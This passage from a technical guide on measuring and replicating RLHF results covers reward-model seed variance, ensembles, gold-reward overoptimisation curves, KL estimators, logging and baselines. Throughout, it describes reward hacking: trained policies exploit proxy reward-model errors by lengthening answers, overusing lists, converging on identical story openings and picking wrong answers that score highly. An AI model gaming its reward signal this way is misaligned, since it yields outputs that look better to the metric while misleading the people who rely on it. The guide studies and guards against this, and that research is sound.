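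| Summaries to choose from | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

Disagreement over the top summary would matter little if the candidates were equally good, so the scores are more informative. With 64 candidates, other reward models with the same pretraining seed measured 89% of the gain that the selecting model measured for its own choices. Models with different pretraining seeds measured only 76%. Part of the gain measured by the selecting model therefore came from its own errors, and models from the same pretraining run shared some of them.

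During PPO training on Reddit summaries, reward models' rankings of the policy's outputs increasingly diverged, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models had different pretraining seeds. Similar accuracy on held-out data is therefore poor evidence that two reward models would produce similar policies.

Whether a replication needs new pretraining seeds depends on the claim. If the claim is about a recipe that specifies a particular pretrained model, that model is fixed and new fine-tuning seeds are enough. If the claim is that reward models of a certain size work well, varying only the fine-tuning seed leaves out a large source of variation.

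### What ensembles can and can't fix

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, usually by averaging them, in the hope that their errors will cancel. Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five models that differed in pretraining seed with ensembles of five that differed only in fine-tuning seed. They used a larger T5 reward model as the judge.

| Test | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
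|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64: win rate over SFT (3B reward models) | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant answers, best of 32: win rate over SFT (3B) | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Assistant answers, PPO with a KL penalty of 0.1: judge's score (220M) | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| Assistant answers, PPO with a KL penalty of 0.025: judge's score (220M) | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Pretraining diversity helped most when the policy had the most freedom to exploit the reward model's errors. Weakening the KL penalty ruined policies trained against single small reward models, but did much less damage to those trained against the pretraining ensemble. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the weaker penalty did not ruin the policies, and the pretraining ensemble's lead over a single model was only 0.23.

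The judge was trained on the same comparisons as the models it was judging, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen those comparisons. PaLM 2's ratings also showed ensembles beating single reward models, but they showed more policies getting worse as they moved away from the SFT model than the first judge's did. A judge trained on the same comparisons can miss errors it shares with the reward model.

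Ensembles left several problems unsolved. After PPO on the assistant task, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of responses in the human comparisons. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the original post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers. In each case, every reward model in the ensemble gave the changed outputs higher scores, so averaging the scores could not prevent the change.

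A short formula explains the limit. If $M$ reward models have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance by 40%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 50%. Averaging also doesn't reduce a bias that every model shares, such as a preference for long summaries.

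Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) were more optimistic in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five reward models on identical data with different fine-tuning seeds, and used a larger reward model instead of people to label the comparisons and judge the results. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They combined the five scores by averaging them, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement. Under best-of-n sampling with noisy labels, the ensembles improved the final score by up to about 75% over single reward models, and the last two methods showed no overoptimisation. With PPO, preventing overoptimisation also required a small KL penalty.

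The different judges probably explain part of the contrast. Coste and colleagues used the larger reward model as their standard of quality. If that model scored long answers too highly, an ensemble that learned the same bias from its labels would look successful. Their main PPO results average three policy seeds, but for each method all three runs used the same ensemble. The results are therefore good evidence about that ensemble, but weaker evidence about how a different set of five reward models would perform.

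Later work has the same gap. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models with the same data and settings, and the models' scores for a single answer about who created Superman varied widely. Raw scores may exaggerate the disagreement, since only differences between scores are meaningful. They then trained 80 GPT-2 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with a penalty that grew with the reward models' disagreement, and report that the second group varied less. Eighty runs per method is an exceptionally large number, but every run used the average score of the same ten reward models.

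Banerjee and colleagues redrew the reward in a simulation with three possible responses, generating 1,000 sets of noisy reward estimates and optimising a policy for each. The policy ended up worse than its starting point in 39% of cases without an adjustment for uncertainty and in 0.15% with one. The researchers chose the noise levels, so the percentages don't apply to real models, but the simulation shows how a training recipe can fail often even if each reward estimate is unbiased.

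*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that averaging is only one way to combine scores, and that each method trades off bias and variance differently. It also cites a 2022 result in which Gleave and Irving used disagreement within an ensemble to choose which comparisons to label and did no better than choosing at random. An ensemble is best treated as a change to the training recipe, so a claim that ensembles reliably help requires training several of them.

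### How error falls with the number of comparisons

None of these experiments measured how much a policy changes when people supply a fresh set of comparisons. Statistical theory gives a partial answer. Liu and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(x,y) = \eta^\top\phi(x,y)$. Here $\phi$ is a list of numbers that a language model computes from the prompt and response, and $\eta$ contains the weights to learn. As the number of comparisons $n$ grows, the estimated weights $\hat\eta$ approach the true weights $\eta^*$ as follows:

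$$\sqrt{n}\,(\hat\eta - \eta^*) \;\longrightarrow\; N(0, \Sigma^*).$$

The matrix $\Sigma^*$ depends on which comparisons people judged. The errors in the weights, and so in the predicted gap between two responses, shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, like the standard error of a win rate.

This result assumes that all annotators have the same preferences and choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, that their judgments are independent, that the features stay fixed, and that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. It also requires far more comparisons than features. Several of these assumptions fail for real reward models, because developers usually train the whole network, which changes the features, and because annotators disagree.

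Calculating a sample size from the result shows why it isn't a usable guide. For pairs like those in the training data, the typical error in the score gap is at least about $2\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $d$ is the number of features (4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model). With the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected, the error would be about 0.5, enough to give one of two equally good responses a 62% predicted chance of being preferred. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take 1.6 million comparisons.

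The true requirement could be much lower, because a few combinations of features may capture most of what people care about. It could also be much higher, because the formula covers only responses like those the annotators saw, and PPO moves the policy towards responses they did not see. More comparisons from the same annotators also give a more precise estimate of only those annotators' tastes. The $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate can help estimate what doubling a dataset might achieve, but a developer still has to measure the variation between datasets directly.

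### Can accuracy replace a downstream test?

Replication would take far fewer resources if a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons predicted how good a policy it would produce. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this with human votes in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They had nine reward models score the same 128,000 responses, 16 for each of 8,000 prompts. They used each reward model's scores to build a set of comparisons, then trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on that set with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes between the nine resulting policies and some untrained models.

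The policies' Arena scores varied with the reward model, from 1172 to 1216, each with a 95% interval of about ±10. The starting model scored 1178; five policies scored above it and four scored slightly below. On the Arena's scale, the best policy would beat the worst about 56% of the time. A larger reward model did not guarantee a better policy, since the largest, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring one.

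Accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of these scores, with a correlation of 0.77, which rose to 0.80 when each reward model's weakest categories of prompt were given more weight. Scores on RewardBench, an older and popular test of reward models, correlated negatively with the policies' scores. However, Frick and colleagues had chosen reward models that did well on RewardBench, which makes it less informative for comparing them.

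Nine reward models are too few to establish how well accuracy predicts success. The usual interval for a correlation $r$ comes from Fisher's transformation, $z = \tfrac12\log\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. For $r = 0.8$ and $n = 9$, this gives

$$z = 1.10 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{6}} = 0.30 \text{ to } 1.90,$$

which converts back to a correlation between 0.29 and 0.96. Accuracy could be an excellent predictor or a weak one. The 12,190 votes don't narrow this interval much, because the unit of replication is the reward model. About 75 reward models would be needed to raise the lower end to 0.7. Even this interval is too generous, since 0.80 was the highest value from a search over many measures and ways of combining them.

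*Preference Proxy Evaluations*, the online summary of the experiment by Frick, Li and colleagues, lists each reward model's accuracy on hard prompts. The correlation between this accuracy and the policies' Arena scores is 0.71 across all nine reward models, but 0.28 without the two Athene models, which are related and took the top two places. Each reward model also seems to have been used to train only one policy, so some of the differences between policies may come from the DPO run.

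Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied the same question without human judges. They made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels. Each model served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they optimized a policy against the proxy and measured its gain in gold reward as a share of the gain from optimizing against the gold reward directly. The correlation between this share and the proxy's accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.64 for PPO. The 90 pairs come from only ten models, so these figures are also less certain than they would be with 90 independent pairs.

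Their theory explains what accuracy should predict in an ideal case. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. A response's true advantage is then on average a fixed share of its apparent advantage. If the proxy has accuracy $A$ against the gold reward, the share is

$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2} = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(A-\tfrac12)\big),$$

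where $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance of the gold reward and $\sigma^2$ that of the noise. An accuracy of 70% means that about 35% of the apparent gain is real, and an accuracy of 80% means about 65%. In this ideal case, two reward models with the same accuracy would be equally useful. In the experiments of Wen and colleagues, proxies with similar accuracy often produced quite different policies. Real errors aren't independent noise, and a policy can seek out the responses where they are largest.

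Accuracy also doesn't measure how quickly a policy can learn from a reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that a more accurate reward model can lead to a worse policy within a fixed training budget if it gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy currently produces. Reinforcement learning uses differences between scores to determine which responses to reinforce. In some cases, even the true reward produced a worse policy than a proxy did, and the best reward model for one language model was not the best for another.

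Accuracy is therefore useful for discarding poor reward models before spending money on policy training. It can't show that a recipe works, because reward models with the same accuracy can produce policies of different quality.

### A nested design

To measure the variation directly, a developer can draw several samples of comparisons, fit one or more reward models to each, and train one or more policies under each reward model. With $D$ samples, $M$ reward models per sample and $R$ policies per reward model, the variance of the average score is

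$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{data}}}{D} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{reward}}}{DM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{policy}}}{DMR}.$$

The table applies this to a budget of six policies when each source of variation has an SD of one point. The last column gives the standard error an analyst would typically report after treating the six scores as independent.

| Samples of comparisons | Reward models in total | Policies in total | True standard error | Reported standard error |
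|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

For a fixed number of policies, the most precise design trains each policy with its own reward model and its own sample of comparisons. The policies' scores are then independent, and the runs-per-arm formula applies if each complete repetition of the recipe counts as one run. Training two policies under each reward model is less precise, but it lets the developer separate the variation due to policy training from the other variation. DPO without a reward model needs only a fresh sample of comparisons and a new seed for each run. When a study compares two methods, both should use the same samples of comparisons.

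The main obstacle is the cost of labels. At \$0.50 per judgment, each new set of 60,000 comparisons costs \$30,000. Splitting one existing set into five parts avoids this expense, but each reward model then learns from only 12,000 comparisons. Its error from the data would be about 2.2 times as large by the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rule, so the experiment would test a weaker recipe.

A better substitute is to resample the annotators with replacement, keeping each person's comparisons together, until the new set is about as large as the original. Each resampled set leaves out roughly 37% of the annotators, which gives a reasonable idea of how much the results depend on who did the labelling. Resampling can't include people the project never hired or prompts it never used. To extend a claim to them, the developer should collect at least one new batch of comparisons from different annotators and run the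 whole recipe on it.

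## What do reward and KL curves show?

During reinforcement learning, developers usually watch the curves for average proxy reward and KL divergence from the reference model. A rising proxy reward shows that the optimiser works, but not that the responses are better.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) includes an example using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 candidate answers, a small reward model selected "A sponge". From 100 candidates, it selected an answer about a tornado, and its score for the selected answer rose from 0.23 to 0.90. A much larger reward model, used in place of human judgment, scored the sponge answer 0.48 and the tornado answer −0.34.

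### Scoring with a second reward model

One check that takes few resources is to score the policy's responses with a reward model that was not used to train it. Anthropic's researchers did this in their 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant. They split their human comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against reward models from the first half and scored the responses with reward models from the second.

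The two scores agreed closely early in training. Later they diverged, and the second score was always lower. The gap shows how much of the apparent gain came from errors specific to the first reward model. Larger reward models were harder to exploit.

The gap probably understates the problem, because reward models fitted to labels from the same project can share errors, as the researchers warned. Still, when the two curves separate, a developer can tell that the proxy reward is no longer a good guide without paying for new labels. The drawback is that each reward model is trained on only half of the comparisons.

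### The gold reward experiments

Gao and colleagues replaced the human labellers with a model to measure overoptimisation precisely. They used the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

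As the policy moved away from its starting point, gold reward rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the curves well, with $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance travelled:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d).$$

The square root is natural because KL grows with the square of a small change in the policy, while reward grows in proportion to the change. In each formula $\alpha$ governs the early gain and $\beta$ governs how quickly the proxy's errors consume it. (This $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty.) Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks:

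$$d^*_{\text{bon}} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}}{2\beta_{\text{bon}}}, \qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1}.$$

Under these formulas, the gain from best-of-n falls back to zero at four times the KL where it peaks, and the gain from reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. The reinforcement learning formula fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

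The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is a prediction made in advance. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats of KL, and then found that it still held at n = 60,000, about 10 nats. They also varied four other things:

- Reward-model size: with larger proxies, gold reward peaked higher and declined more slowly. The coefficients changed smoothly with size, roughly in proportion to its logarithm.
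- Number of comparisons: more data gave higher gold reward and less overoptimisation, but the coefficients followed no clean trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not help, whereas 8,000 different comparisons did.
- Policy size: a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, since it started from a higher gold reward. Both peaked at almost the same KL.
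- KL penalty: a penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given KL, but it brought no measurable improvement in gold reward at that KL.

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early, which surprises people who think of the penalty as protection against a bad reward model. This is consistent with Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that a weak penalty ruined some policies, because a policy with a weak penalty also moves further from its starting point. Gao and colleagues caution that their result may be sensitive to other training settings, and they tested it with only one policy size and one reward model size.

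The paper does not report the number of seeds. It mentions repeats only in the caption to one graph, where most points average "multiple seeds". This omission matters less for the effect of reward-model size, because every size required a separately trained model and large random differences between them would have disrupted the smooth trend. (Gao and colleagues left out two still smaller reward models, which performed near chance and did not fit the trend.) The claim about policy size lacks this support, because two policies are too few to establish a trend.

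The gold reward also leaves out labeller error by design, because it labels every pair consistently and is by definition the standard of quality. Human labellers make mistakes and can be fooled, so a policy that scores well by their labels may still not be what they wanted.

### Repeated rounds of training

A common remedy for overoptimisation is to collect new comparisons on the latest policy's responses, fit a new reward model and train again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$ and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold reward is

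$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d + \beta_{\text{RL}}\log k).$$

The gain from extra rounds is $\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d\log k$, so each extra round adds less than the one before. The second round adds $0.69\,\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d$ and the fourth adds $0.29\,\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d$.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, 70-million-parameter reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once KL exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL. Most methods improved little after the third round, and every method still showed some overoptimisation.

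The most reliable method was to train each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restart the policy from the SFT model. When training continued from the latest policy instead, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not exceed zero in the third or fourth.

By the fourth round, the best recipe's reward model had learned from four times as many comparisons as in the first, so part of its improvement came from having more data rather than fresher data. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons still did much better than the first-round model, so fresh comparisons help too. The first-round model was also easy to beat if Gao and colleagues' threshold of 2,000 comparisons applies to these models.

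Anthropic's researchers tested the same question in 2022 with human judges and equal amounts of data. They compared two 52-billion-parameter policies. The first used a reward model trained on about 44,000 comparisons of early models' responses. For the second, they replaced two thirds of those comparisons with comparisons of responses from newer and better models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, but there was only one run of each.

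Wolf and colleagues used eight seeds for every configuration except one, which had four. This is unusually thorough for RLHF. Each seed took about 35 GPU-hours for the four rounds and another 18 for scoring the responses with the gold model, so eight seeds would cost roughly \$1,300 at \$3 per GPU-hour. Large models would cost far more, but small ones are enough to show how a training recipe can fail.

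They pooled the measurements from all seeds, sorted them into bands of KL, and averaged the gold reward in each band. Runs that drift far from the initial model contribute more to the high-KL bands, so different parts of the averaged curve can reflect different runs. A safer method is to estimate each run's reward at a few fixed KL values, average these estimates across runs, and state how many runs reached each value.

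### How much KL can a dataset support?

If more comparisons make a reward model harder to exploit, a developer with more data can afford more KL. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive how much more. In their model, the gold rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the gain $\Delta$ over the starting policy satisfies

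$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Up to a point, extra KL buys extra reward. Beyond it the comparisons contain too little information to guide further optimisation. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable set of comparisons can achieve a gain of the same form, with $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$ in place of the second term. By these bounds, doubling the data raises the useful KL budget by only about 0.35 to 0.7 nats.

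In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n sampling optimised against reward models of up to 4 billion parameters. The peak gold reward followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely ($R^2 = 0.992$ for the smallest reward model). A plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well (0.990), so the data are much stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The improvement may therefore come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of comparisons.

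Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train any policies, whereas PPO can drift towards responses that the fixed model would almost never write. A developer should take from their work that the KL budget needs to grow slowly with the data, but should measure the actual limit.

### When the gold reward is also a proxy

Outside Gao and colleagues' synthetic set-up, a gold reward is just another learned model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used online DPO to train policies to write stories. In online DPO, the policy keeps generating new pairs of responses and a judge picks the better one in each pair. Some judges gave only a verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, agreed with those votes on 79% of held-out pairs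 of human-written stories.

The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on those human-written stories, but in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak gold rating. This is further evidence that measuring a reward model's accuracy on fixed data can't replace training a policy with it.

The seven-out-of-eight result is less certain than it looks. Even if the eight settings had been independent, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. They were not independent, because four of them used the same pair of judges. The confidence intervals cover uncertainty in the ratings but not differences between training runs.

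A second judge gives more reason for doubt. Raychev and colleagues had another model compare stories from two of the settings, where the gold ratings favoured the verdict-only judges by 135 and 269 Elo points. On the usual Elo scale, those leads imply win rates of about 69% and 82%. With the second judge, the win rates were 42.5% and 62.5%, or 52.5% over all 80 comparisons, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%. Raychev and colleagues rightly call this inconclusive about which kind of judge is better, but the interval excludes an advantage as large as the gold ratings imply. The gold judge also gave verdicts without reasoning, so it may share preferences with the verdict-only judges.

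### Estimating KL from samples

The horizontal axis of these graphs is also an estimate. An exact KL would require a sum over every possible response, so developers estimate it from responses that the policy generates. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, describe the two common estimators. Let $r_t$ be the reference model's probability for the $t$-th token divided by the policy's probability for it. Then

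$$\hat K_1 = -\sum_t \log r_t, \qquad \hat K_3 = \sum_t \big(r_t - 1 - \log r_t\big).$$

The first estimator is the plain log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole response. The second adds $r_t - 1$ at each token. This leaves the expected value unchanged because $r_t$ averages exactly 1 over the policy's own samples. When the two models are close, the added term cancels most of the noise. It also makes every term zero or positive, whereas the plain estimate for a single response can be negative.

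A choice between two words shows the difference. In the first row below, the policy has moved only slightly from the reference model. In the second, it has almost stopped using a word that the reference model uses half the time.

| Probability of the first word: policy, reference | True KL per token | SD of plain estimate | SD of low-variance estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.20 | 0.005 |
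| 0.001, 0.5 | 0.685 | 0.22 | 15.6 |

In the first case, a response of 200 such tokens has a true KL of about 4 nats, but the plain estimate from one response has a standard deviation of 2.8. About 8% of responses would give a negative estimate. Averaging over 256 responses reduces the standard error to 0.18.

In the second case the "low-variance" estimator is about 70 times noisier than the plain one, almost entirely because of the rare word, for which $r_t$ is 500. About 90% of 100-token samples will not contain that word, and they will give an estimate of 0.19 instead of 0.69. A developer could therefore badly underestimate drift when a policy has stopped producing many of the reference model's common outputs, which is when an accurate figure matters most.

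*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) recommends a third estimator, based on a standard technique called Rao–Blackwellisation. At each position it computes the KL over the whole vocabulary instead of using only the sampled token. It is unbiased and never has higher variance than the plain estimator. In the paper's experiments it reduced the variance significantly, while other alternatives achieved little or had unbounded variance. Some developers instead use half the squared log-ratio. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) found that this estimate has a smaller error than the plain one in small samples but a larger error in large samples, because its bias remains after the noise averages out.

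The choice of estimator affects training as well as measurement. An estimator can give the right KL on average and still push the policy in the wrong direction. The plain estimator works as intended when developers subtract it from the reward. If they add it to the loss and differentiate it, its gradient averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

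The policy then receives noise instead of a penalty. Shah and colleagues found that, with rewards for correct mathematics answers, this set-up could make training unstable, and subtracting the low-variance estimator from the reward could make training collapse. By contrast, according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), the squared estimator's value is biased, but its gradient is unbiased when the policy trains on its own fresh responses.

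Two runs with the same nominal penalty can therefore have quite different effective penalties. A report should state the KL estimator and where it enters training. Developers should also save the raw measurements. Raychev and colleagues had only smoothed KL values for some of their runs, and a few of those values were negative.

### Comparing methods at equal KL and at their best

The reward–KL frontier is the highest reward a method reaches at each KL. Comparing only final scores can mislead, since one method may score higher only because its policy moved further from the reference policy. At equal KL, a difference in gold reward is more likely to reflect the method. The vertical axis must show an independent reward or a human win rate, because with proxy reward on that axis, Gao and colleagues' KL penalty would have looked like an improvement.

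A comparison at one KL value isn't enough either. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, best-of-n achieved a given gain with far less KL than reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Based on these curves, a developer who must stay close to the reference model, perhaps to preserve its other abilities, would choose best-of-n, while one who cares only about the best attainable responses would choose reinforcement learning.

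Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across different algorithms. A policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, and those changes also increase KL. Equal-KL comparisons are most informative between versions of one algorithm, such as PPO with two different reward models.

"At their best" also needs a definition. With one trained judge, Raychev and colleagues' policy peaked at a gold rating of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460. With an untrained judge, the policy was at 542 at that step. The trained judge therefore gives the better result if the comparison uses peaks, but not if it uses step 460. Choosing the peak is a form of checkpoint selection, so the peak score needs to be confirmed on fresh prompts.

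### Best-of-n as a reference curve

For best-of-n sampling, simple formulas give both the KL and the win rate. Suppose every response has a different reward and the model is very unlikely to write the same response twice. Rank all possible responses by reward and let $u$ be a response's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random response has a uniformly distributed $u$. The best of $n$ has $u$ below a given value only if all $n$ responses do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$. The KL from the original policy is then

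$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

because $\mathbb{E}[\log u] = -1/n$ under this density. The win rate against a fresh response from the original policy is the average value of $u$, which is $n/(n+1)$.

| n | KL (nats) | Win rate by the selecting reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
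| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% |

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the KL formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound, as is $n/(n+1)$ for the win rate. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely responses, one better than the other. The KL never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats for any $n$, while the formula grows without limit. At $n = 16$ the win rate would be about 75%, counting identical responses as half a win, while the formula gives 94%. The formulas are accurate for long answers, which rarely repeat, but can be far off for one-word answers.

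A developer can compare a training run with these numbers. If a PPO policy has drifted 20 nats and wins 94% of comparisons according to its own reward model, best-of-16 would achieve the same proxy win rate with 1.84 nats. Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-n matched or beat more complicated methods at equal KL. Those results don't establish whether it is also a good choice for the same amount of computation.

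The 94% win rate is judged by the same reward model that selects the responses, and it would be 94% even if that model scored responses at random. The win rate by a better standard depends on the reward model's accuracy. In Wen and colleagues' ideal case of independent errors, a reward model with 70% accuracy would give a true win rate of about 78% at n = 16.

### What to log in every run

Most of the useful measurements need only a fixed set of prompts outside the training data and a few hundred sampled responses at each checkpoint.

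| Measurement | How to take it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | The average score from the reward model used in training | No rise, which suggests a bug or a penalty that is too strong |
| Independent reward | A reward model fitted to other comparisons, ideally from other annotators | A fall, or a growing gap from the proxy reward |
| KL | The sum over each response and the average per token, with the estimator named | A sudden jump, or much more KL than best-of-n needs for the same proxy win rate |
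| Response length | The mean and the spread, and the share of responses cut off at the limit | Growth that accompanies the rise in reward |
| Entropy | The average of minus the log-probability that the policy gives its own tokens | A steep fall, which means that responses are becoming alike |

Total KL is summed over tokens, so a policy can raise it by writing longer answers. Logging the average KL per token and the response length helps to separate this effect from larger changes per token. Gao and colleagues mention that, in other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up, policies wrote very long answers even where people would have preferred short ones.

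Entropy can reveal that a policy's responses have become too similar, which no reward curve shows. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, the policy had a high gold rating, but 94% of its stories had the same opening line. A judge who sees two stories at a time can't notice this, so developers should also read a sample of responses side by side.

Human win rates are the most expensive measurement in the list, but the only one that doesn't rely on a model to judge quality. When Anthropic's researchers had crowdworkers compare snapshots from different points in training, the ratings did not match what the reward models predicted. A developer could compare an early, a middle and the final checkpoint with the starting model, using 500 prompts for each, which is enough to detect a 57% win rate with 90% power. Comparing the middle and final checkpoints directly would test whether the last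 part of training did harm.

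## What should the trained model be compared with?

A gain is the difference between two scores, so it can be large because the trained model is good or because the baseline is poor. Each baseline below tests a different explanation for a gain.

| Baseline | Explanation it tests | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model with its recommended prompt and decoding settings | Training only helped the model cope with a poor test set-up | A few evaluations |
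| SFT on the preferred responses | Good examples produced the gain, and the comparisons added nothing | A short training run |
| Best-of-n with the same reward model | The reward model produced the gain, and sampling could have achieved it without training | n responses per test prompt |
| Training on random rewards or shuffled labels | The algorithm raises the score whatever the feedback | Several training runs |
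| A reward for length, or a length-matched comparison | The judge prefers longer answers | Several training runs, or a new analysis |
| An established method, tuned as hard as the new one | The researchers searched harder for settings that suit the new method | A full search |

The best evidence on weak baselines comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where outsiders can repeat a test with few resources. The same explanations can account for gains from RLHF and DPO.

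### The starting model at its best

The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model that specialises in mathematics, can depend heavily on the prompt. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that, before any further training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and 64.4% when made to begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python". *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later paper by the same researchers, reports that meaningless placeholder text raised accuracy by 19.4 points over the model's default prompt. A training method that adds 15 points to the default score may therefore do no more than a different prompt could.

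In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, including "Spurious Rewards". They compared each paper's score for the starting model with the developer's figures or with a standardised evaluation. Most of the papers had substantially understated the baseline, and in several, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when evaluated correctly.

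The table shows three of the gains that Shao and colleagues reported, recalculated with a baseline of 64.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. That score comes from a standardised evaluation. Two other research groups had measured 63.6% and 64.8%.

| Training reward | Reported before and after | Reported gain | Gain over a baseline of 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 49.4% → 78.5% | 29.1 points | 14.2 points |
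| Random | 49.4% → 70.8% | 21.4 points | 6.5 points |
| Any answer in the required format | 49.4% → 63.2% | 13.8 points | −1.1 points |

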